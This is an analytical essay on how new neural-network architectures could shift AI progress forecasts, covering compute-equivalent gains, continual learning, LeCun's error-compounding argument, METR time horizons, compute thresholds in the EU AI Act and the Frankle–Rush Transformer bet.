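The effect of a new architecture on the pace of AI progress depends on how far present models can go without it. A design that only makes training cheaper would move forecast dates forward by months. If present models lack an important ability, progress could slow until a new design provides it, then speed up. And if language models can't reach human-level ability at all, the arrival of human-level AI depends on a discovery whose date nobody can predict.

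### Converting a gain into time

A cheaper architecture has the same effect as a larger training budget. If training compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a compute-equivalent gain of $G$ is worth

$$12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

With fivefold growth a year, the 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot claims for Kimi K3 would save about seven months, and a tenfold gain about 17. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend of 4.5-fold growth but predicts about 3.5-fold in future, partly because developers probably won't keep lengthening their training runs. If growth slows, a given gain saves more time, because developers would otherwise wait longer for the same improvement.

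| Gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 3.5× a year | Effective compute grows 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2.5× | 7 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 22 months | 10 months |

The 1.5-fold gain is roughly what the Allen Institute measured for its 7-billion-parameter hybrid. The last column also counts other improvements in method. If these cut the compute needed to a third each year while compute budgets grow fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a single gain saves less time.

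A constant gain brings progress forward once, and progress then continues at its old rate. A gain that grows with compute keeps lengthening the lead. Chen and colleagues project that the gain from their modified Transformer would rise from 1.8x to 2.7x. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would extend a lead of four months to seven.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much computing time several changes can save together. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. An 11-fold saving is equivalent to about 18 months of growth at fivefold a year. But DeepSeek combined latent attention with a mixture of experts and lower-precision arithmetic, so the change in attention accounts for only part of the saving.

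### Gains that forecasts already include

Adding these months to a published forecast can count the same progress twice, because many forecasts already assume that methods will keep improving. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists three estimates of yearly efficiency gains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026). Epoch AI's halving time of eight months implies a factor of 2.8, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed about 4, and another study by Gundlach and colleagues found about 3.

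A forecast that assumes efficiency triples every year already includes a 2.5-fold gain every ten months. If a new architecture provides a 2.5-fold gain as part of next year's threefold improvement, and all other work provides the remaining factor of 1.2, the forecast doesn't change. If the 2.5-fold gain comes on top of the usual improvement, efficiency rises 7.5-fold that year, and the forecast becomes about four months earlier.

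The usual rate is itself very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell. Including post-training, it fell an estimated 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a 2.5-fold gain would be three or four months of ordinary progress.

### Cheaper long inputs for agents and reinforcement learning

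Researchers usually measure compute-equivalent gains in pretraining on fairly short passages, so the estimates can leave out how much a more efficient architecture helps with long tasks. An agent that works for hours has to keep track of its earlier steps, the files it has read and the output of its tools. In designs such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the arithmetic per token rises only slightly with context length, so users have less reason to discard this record.

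Reinforcement learning could benefit too. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Every attempt requires decoding. Suppose decoding takes 80 per cent of the time in such a run, and a new architecture makes it six times faster, as *Kimi Linear* reported at one million tokens. The run then takes a third of the time, so the model can make three times as many attempts in the same time. The saving would be much smaller with short attempts.

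However, more attempts may not improve the model much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning needs about a million times more compute to improve a model by as much as one GPT generation. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of compute, a threefold increase in compute gives only 8 per cent of that improvement. Ord's estimate is tentative because he worked from a few public charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

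A longer context helps only if the model can use the information in it. In the end-to-end test-time training experiments, the model processed 128,000 tokens quickly but found a hidden number only 5 per cent of the time. An agent with that memory could work for a day on little compute but forget an instruction it received at the start.

### If present models lack an ability

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects new ideas to matter more than size. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with another age of research beginning in 2026. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. If training runs grow fivefold a year, that increase would take almost three years. His main concern was generalisation, since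 models that do well on benchmarks often disappoint in practical work.

Patel (2025) makes a similar case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers pay for environments that train models in specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. He argues that this work would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI isn't imminent if they can't.

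His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could easily train an image classifier for this. But another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job contains many small tasks like this. People are valuable partly because they learn each task from a few corrections, without a custom training programme.

An architecture that learned this way would greatly increase what AI can do in the economy, but Patel doubts the change would be sudden. He compares it with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated and later models improved over years. He expects early versions of continual learning soon, but thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. Competitors would copy the first success, and the thousandth copy of an AI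 consultant would learn fewer new things than the first.

Patel's argument depends on how much developers can achieve without this ability. He accepts that training common skills once and copying them to every user is efficient. Longer context also lets a model consult notes from earlier work. These substitutes could automate many jobs but still fail at those that change from day to day.

### Can AI research supply the missing ability?

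*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, replies to the argument from data. Forethought accepts that today's methods would need enormous amounts of data to automate the whole economy. But it expects AI systems to become very good at AI research first, and then to design a method that learns from as little data as people do.

This could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while hardware grows slowly. Forethought argues that the resulting learning method would probably work outside the data centre. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. The Transformer was also first used for text and now processes images and sound. Once such a method exists, 1,000 people recording their work for four months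 would give it more than 300 years of experience in a job.

Patel finds the first step implausible because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for most of a century. Forethought answers that AI systems doing research can compensate for poor learning with speed, knowledge and a huge number of copies. AI might therefore match human researchers while still needing much more data to learn a new skill.

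Forethought expects data shortages to slow this process without preventing acceleration. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 per cent delay makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes less time than the one before. This example shows only that a constant percentage delay doesn't remove an acceleration that would have happened anyway.

Forethought disagrees less with Patel about the next few years. It says a lack of suitable data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, especially if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly. It is also unsure whether training from scratch will ever match humans' ability to learn from few examples, so it also relies on several other routes, including in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods.

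### LeCun's case that language models are a dead end

LeCun goes further than Patel and argues that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In an interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that they lack, or have only in a primitive form, an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He was discussing models such as GPT-4, and later ones are much better at reasoning and long tasks. He still held his main view in July 2026, when he told a conference in Paris that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

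One of LeCun's arguments compares text with vision. In the interview, he put a language model's training text at $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes and the visual input of a four-year-old at $10^{15}$ bytes, about 50 times as much. His slides from September 2025 give $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes for text and $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ for the child, which are nearly equal. Counting bytes is a poor test because successive moments of vision contain much the same information. A stronger form of the argument is that text leaves out much of what people learn by watching and acting. To address this, LeCun proposes training world models on video, audio and other sensory data, according to Brown University's (2026) report of a lecture.

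His other well-known argument concerns the way language models write. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance that an answer is correct is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. For a 10,000-token answer to have an even chance, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 14,000. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun wrote in his 2025 slides that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. He also stated in the slides that the calculation assumes errors are independent, which he had called "a very strong assumption" in the interview.

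### Do errors compound without correction?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates three assumptions in the error-compounding formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers. Allowing recovery makes a large difference. Suppose a model leaves the right path with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.1. In the long run, it is on the right path $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or about 91 per cent, of the time, however long the task. Programs that check each step of a proof or run code can make such recovery possible. Miranda proposes testing this recovery model against the formula but doesn't report results.

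The error rate also varies within an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens. If a 10,000-token answer has 100 key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent and the rest have a rate of one in a million, the chance of a correct answer is 36 per cent. If every token had an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance would be practically zero.

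Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't always make long outputs look more reliable, because one mistake can cause others. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured accumating errors in text from models of the GPT-2 era. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple formula in which earlier errors raise the later failure rate. If the risk of failure at each step starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, it reaches 0.7 per cent after 200 steps. The paper doesn't fit these parameters to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also derives limits on long outputs, but assumes that later tokens can't undo an earlier mistake.

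Results on long tasks provide a better test. The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's data fairly well. This is close to LeCun's formula, but the risk kept falling in newer models. Halving the risk doubles the time horizon, and METR (2026) reports that time horizons grew exponentially and that growth in 2025 was in line with the earlier trend.

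A reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) then suggested that the risk also falls as a task goes on. He fitted curves of the form

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $s$ sets the time scale. A constant risk gives $\kappa = 1$, and a smaller value means a falling risk. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with the same 50 per cent time horizon.

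| Value of $\kappa$ | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Task four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 93% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 31% |

Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that these curves can't establish whether agents become less likely to fail as they work, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with success halving every 15 minutes, and half are easy, with success halving every four hours. Overall success is 45 per cent at one hour and 25 per cent at four hours. If every task had the same constant risk of failure, 45 per cent at one hour would imply only 4 per cent at four hours. The risk therefore appears to fall over time, even though it never changes within any task.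 Researchers need repeated runs on the same tasks to tell the two explanations apart.

The 2026 results therefore undermine the claim that a fixed error rate makes long outputs bound to fail, though they don't prove that agents correct their mistakes. Compounding errors aren't a reason to favour JEPA in particular, since its planners also base each prediction on the last. LeWAM succeeded in 94.7 per cent of Push-T trials with goals 25 steps away, but in only 43.3 per cent with goals 100 steps away. If the four 25-step stretches were independent, the success rate at 100 steps would be 80 per cent. LeCun's argument about physical experience doesn't depend on the formula and remains open.

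### A late paradigm that advances suddenly

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but expects a very different outcome. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers haven't discovered. He guesses that AI based on such an algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years. Once it first looks relevant to human-level AI, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence.

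Byrnes expects such a system to need about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Ten H100 processors running at peak speed could do that much arithmetic in about three weeks. He thinks even one gaming graphics card might be enough, given more time. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and forecasters could learn almost nothing about its progress from the scaling laws for language models.

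The jump would be sudden because the new system wouldn't begin by imitating human text. Language models became useful early because they copied what people already knew. A system that learns from its own experience would have to discover most things for itself, so it might look unimpressive for years. Byrnes argues that once it could reach human understanding this way, it would need little further research to go beyond it.

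One commenter on the post expects a slower transition because a weak and inefficient version would probably come first. Developers would combine it with language models and imitation learning to make it useful sooner, and would run it on the largest available clusters long before anyone could train it on a gaming card. The commenter estimates that an AlphaZero-like system needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go.

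How long it takes to increase compute 30- to 300-fold depends on how much the first human-level system needs. If it runs on one graphics card, a developer can rent 300 cards the same day. If it already fills the largest cluster, the increase takes two to three and a half years, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. Byrnes's forecast therefore depends heavily on his estimate of the brain's compute, for which the evidence is indirect.

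Other replies to *Foom & Doom 1* dispute whether such a paradigm exists. One points out that Mamba, xLSTM and similar designs perform as well as the Transformer but not much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another answers that the whole approach could be the bottleneck. The measured gains fit both explanations, because all these models learn mainly by predicting text.

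Someone who rejects language models as a route to human-level AI could still forecast either slow or fast progress. If LeCun's or Byrnes's premise is right, progress towards human-level AI could stall for years. The pace after that depends on how much compute and engineering the replacement needs.

### What delays a switch

Even a better architecture has to compete with a Transformer whose software and training settings have been improved for years. Developers of linear attention had to restructure its training to suit graphics processors, and poor software support contributed to MiniMax's return to full attention. A new design may also need its own tuning, as Chen and colleagues' modified Transformer did.

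At fivefold growth, a 1.5-fold saving puts a developer three months ahead, so one who spends an extra three months rewriting software and retuning a model gains nothing on that release. A tenfold saving would justify more than a year of such work. This helps explain why developers more readily adopt changes that fit into an existing Transformer than complete replacements.

Switching costs also fall over time. Other developers of KDA models can use Moonshot's code for reusing processed prompts, and distillation lets a lab convert an existing Transformer at a small fraction of its pretraining cost. A stall in scaling would also speed up the search for new architectures. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that all the large labs could turn to research at once if larger models stopped yielding gains.

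### AI systems that search for architectures

AI could shorten both the search for a new architecture and the rewriting of software for it. Forethought expects companies to run a massive parallel search for new methods if current ones reach a limit, but Byrnes expects language models to help only as ordinary research tools do. Forethought's case is mainly a projection and gives no example of an AI system finding a successor to the Transformer.

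The compute needed to test ideas may limit such a search more than the supply of ideas does. At 40 per cent of peak speed, an H100 performs $10^{18}$ FLOP in about 42 minutes, so testing 1,000 designs at that scale takes about 700 GPU-hours. Testing them at $10^{22}$ FLOP each takes about 7 million GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Small tests can eliminate most bad designs, but they can also miss good ones. Chen and colleagues' boundary operator saved only 12 per cent at $10^{18}$ FLOP, a gain that a poor choice of learning rate could easily hide.

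Finding a new architecture would create a further difficulty, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about Transformers from a vast amount of human writing and code. A new architecture would have no textbooks or tutorials, so AI systems doing research might understand it less well than the Transformer if they need many examples to learn. They could write their own training material, but producing enough would take time and compute.

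Forethought regards scale-dependent gains as a more serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. Its models use a number $r$, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without more hardware only if $r$ is above 1. If past methods improved half as much at a fixed training budget, the estimate of $r$ would halve, so a value of 1.5 would become 0.75 and progress would slow down.

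## Would forecasts survive a change of architecture?

A new architecture would affect two common forecasting tools differently. A scaling law predicts loss from training compute, but developers fit it to one architecture and training recipe, so they have to refit it when they change the architecture. A capability trend, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon, predicts what the best models will be able to do at a given date, whatever methods developers use. It can continue through a change of architecture, but only if the new design improves models at about the usual pace.

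### Scaling laws and trends over time

Applying an old scaling law to a new architecture can cause a large error. In the extrapolated fits of Gundlach and colleagues, training with $10^{22}$ FLOP gives a reducible loss of 1.33 for an LSTM and 0.78 for a Transformer. A forecaster who had only the LSTM curve would have expected a reducible loss of 0.78 to require about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, some 3,000 times more compute.

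The constants can change even when the architecture stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found a scaling exponent of 0.093 for their Transformers, while the Chinchilla study found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. Ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by 19 per cent with the first exponent and by 30 per cent with the second.

The Capabilities Index doesn't depend on any one design. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks in a statistical model that places AI systems on a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. But the trend could break even without a change of architecture, because extending it assumes that compute, data and research effort will keep growing roughly as before. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress, since the largest gains they found grow with scale.

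### Did past switches bend the trends?

AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, but probably not because of a new architecture. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also dates a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

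A reasoning model doesn't need a new architecture. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, which scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024. R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. Epoch AI puts progress among non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, so the same improvement would have taken them about 13 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the bend more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of four measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside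 tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the test can't isolate one cause. The three measures that accelerated also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

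Mixtures of experts and hybrids had no such visible effect. The table compares the index scores of some models whose designs are public with the best score when each was released.

| Model | Notable change | Release | Score | Best score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | mixture of experts | December 2023 | 118.0 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | mixture of experts, latent attention | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 |
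| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | February 2026 | 147.2 | 156.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba-2 hybrid | June 2026 | 143.1 | 161.7 |
| Kimi K3 | KDA hybrid | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 |

None of these models set a new record, so none could have directly changed the frontier trend. The frontier rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

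Kimi K3 is the best candidate for a jump caused by a hybrid design. It scored 6.3 points more than Moonshot's K2.6, released three months earlier, while the frontier trend implied a rise of about 3.5. But K3 is also much larger than its predecessors and used new data and training methods. An updated version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash made a comparable advance that July, scoring 154.4, compared with 149.2 for the larger V4-Pro in April.

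A clean test would require knowing when each leading model changed its architecture, which the companies that build them rarely disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could have adopted a hybrid architecture at any point. The trend since late 2024 has been smooth, so no change of architecture visibly disrupted it, but outsiders can't tell how many such changes occurred.

The bend of 2024 also shows that extending the trend can mislead forecasters. Someone who extended the earlier pace of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the best score in June 2024, would have expected a score of 162.5 in mid-2028. Claude Fable 5 reached it two years sooner. If a change in training could cause an error of that size, a new architecture could too.

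METR's time horizon is now less useful for spotting another bend in the trend. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, puts the longest measured horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. If a new design raised the horizon from 20 hours to 60, METR's current tasks might not measure the difference well.

### Why a better architecture may go unnoticed

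Tests on small models can miss a design whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a design could even perform worse in small models and better in large ones.

Suppose a new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.8 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, which means that it needs 25 per cent more compute than the Transformer. Suppose also that the gain grows by half with every hundredfold increase in compute:

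| Training compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | 0.8 | 42 minutes |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 1.2 | 3 days |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 1.8 | 10 months |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2.7 | 79 years |

A laboratory that tests hundreds of ideas at $10^{18}$ FLOP would discard this one. To notice the pattern, it would have to train the design at several sizes and compare the slopes, which takes far more compute than a single test. Limits on compute could therefore delay the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

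Poor tuning can also make a good method look bad. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer, was inherently worse than the more elaborate Adam for training Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small difference between the two with the right settings. Poor early results are therefore weak evidence against a new architecture.

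The opposite mistake is to adopt a design whose weakness appears only in large models or on hard tasks, as MiniMax did with its early hybrids. The result is a disappointing model, whereas an overlooked strength could bring faster progress than forecasters predicted.

A new architecture is more likely to surprise outsiders than its developer. A laboratory would probably see a steeper scaling curve in medium-sized runs months before it trained a leading model. If it kept the result secret, outsiders would see only a sudden rise in benchmark scores. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would give even less warning, since it wouldn't show up in benchmark trends until it became useful.

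### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some rules use training compute to identify powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The rule is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but as training becomes more efficient, the same compute produces a more capable model. If Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain applied at this scale, a model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would fall below the threshold but match an older design trained with $10^{25}$.

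Ordinary progress has the same effect even without a new architecture. Anson Ho's best guess in his Epoch AI article is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. His 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. For a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today, this implies:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
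| 2× | $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 10× | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{23}$ FLOP |
| 50× | $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |

Ho argues from these rates that soon after leading models can help a novice make a biological weapon, many more people may have enough compute to train such a model themselves.

If efficiency gains grow with scale, however, this may happen more slowly than estimates based on leading models suggest. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP might cut it by only a factor of three in a run a thousand times smaller, so developers with little compute would gain less from it.

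A threshold on training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved performance as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models use much more computation per answer. A model below the threshold can therefore gain abilities that once required a training run above it.

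The AI Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can change the compute threshold and classify models below it as posing systemic risk. Regular updates could keep up with steady progress, but a sudden gain from a new architecture would be harder to handle because officials would have to learn of it from the developer or from tests of the finished model. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for measuring how dangerous they are.

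### Smooth progress or rare jumps?

Many forecasts treat progress from new methods as smooth. According to Gundlach and colleagues, training efficiency improves exponentially over time, regardless of how much compute a developer uses, in both the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues and the economic model GATE by Erdil and colleagues.

Gundlach and colleagues think the historical record is more uneven, with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. If so, a forecast of steady growth can get the total for a decade right and still be wrong about most individual years. Suppose efficiency grows 729-fold in six years, an average of threefold a year. It might have doubled every year, with one new architecture adding a further factor of about 11. A forecast of threefold growth every year would then be too high for five of the six years and too low for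 the year the new architecture arrived, when efficiency would rise about 23-fold.

The average is still useful for a rough forecast of what AI will be able to do in ten years. It accounts for new architectures without naming them, provided that such discoveries remain about as frequent as before. For a forecast of next year, the average hides the main uncertainty, which is whether a jump will happen and how large it will be. A better forecast would give the ordinary rate and a separate probability and size for a jump. The evidence for those two numbers is poor, because language modelling had only one clear jump in the period these researchers studied, the arrival of the Transformer.

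### A bet on the Transformer

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether the Transformer would keep its lead. Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on 1 January 2027. In Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, the comparison covers "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

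Rush bet against the Transformer because of S4, the state-space model that preceded Mamba. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he said he wanted to believe a small academic lab could still come up with something radically new. He had also reviewed the Transformer's first five years and concluded that nothing important had changed in its core structure.

Even then, Rush expected to lose. He saw the bet as a test of how science works as much as of which model is best. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so he thought companies would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected hardware designers to build chips around the Transformer, which would make alternatives harder to try.

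Forecasters mostly expect Rush to lose, though with very different confidence. The probability of a Transformer victory has stood at 64 per cent on Manifold, where people bet with play money. On a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), the forecast rose from 90 per cent with 16 forecasters to 98 per cent with 19. One Manifold trader stopped betting on Rush's side after concluding that researchers would turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning.

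Part of the difference may come from the word "Transformer-like". Rush himself wasn't sure in 2022 whether a diffusion model made mostly of Transformer blocks would count. A Manifold trader reported his view that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are Transformers. Hybrids are harder to classify, and other prediction markets show how much depends on the definition:

- A Manifold market on whether the first artificial general intelligence will be a Transformer asks whether attention does most of the work of moving information between tokens. It counts linear attention but excludes state-space models such as Mamba.
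- Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires an encoder or decoder with multi-head self-attention, among other components.

If we count layers, Kimi K3 passes the first test, because its KDA layers use a form of linear attention and the rest use latent attention. IBM's Granite 4.0-H fails, since 36 of its 40 layers use Mamba-2. Yet Mamba-2 is mathematically a form of linear attention with a decay gate, so the test counts KDA as attention but not a nearly identical layer. A stricter test that required softmax attention in most layers would exclude K3 too.

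The natural reading of the bet favours Frankle. Tan and colleagues found that all the leading open-weight models they examined still retrieve individual tokens, and no model without attention is known to lead on general language benchmarks. But the best closed models have undisclosed designs, so a judge would have to assume they are Transformer-like. Rush could lose even though descendants of the model that inspired his bet now make up most of the layers in some released systems.

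### What would signal a real break

A faster trend would take some time to show in the Capabilities Index, because individual scores near the frontier have a margin of error of about 3 points. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best score would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above it after six. One surprising release would therefore be weak evidence, but several over half a year would be hard to dismiss. The scores wouldn't show whether the cause was a new architecture, better data or AI systems speeding up research. Globaia reports that METR estimated, in an assessment published in November 2026, that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

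A better scaling exponent would be more direct evidence. Researchers would have to tune the new architecture and the Transformer separately, fit both over several sizes, and then train both at a larger scale to check the predictions. Training both matters because Chen and colleagues trained only their modified model at the largest size. Even a small rise in the exponent, from 0.093 to 0.100, would make the compute-equivalent gain grow by a factor of about 1.4 with every hundredfold increase in compute. Independent confirmation of such a rise would justify refitting forecasts before any product appeared.

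Another sign would be a leading model that keeps no retrievable record of individual tokens. It would have to match the best models at finding exact details in long documents, as well as on general benchmarks, where weak recall is easy to miss. Low prices for long inputs wouldn't be enough evidence, since sparse attention can also lower those prices. The developer would have to disclose the architecture or let outside researchers inspect it.

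The clearest break would be a world model that outperformed language models on a broad range of tasks without relying on language. Success on Push-T or with one robot arm wouldn't qualify, nor would a JEPA that supplies visual features to a language model. A convincing test would give the system unfamiliar objects, places and goals and require it to plan for hours instead of seconds. The Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon would probably not capture such a system's abilities at first, because they mainly measure work done with text and code. Forecasters who expect progress to come from world models therefore need a comparable long-run measure of physical tasks, with results for language-based systems on the same tasks.
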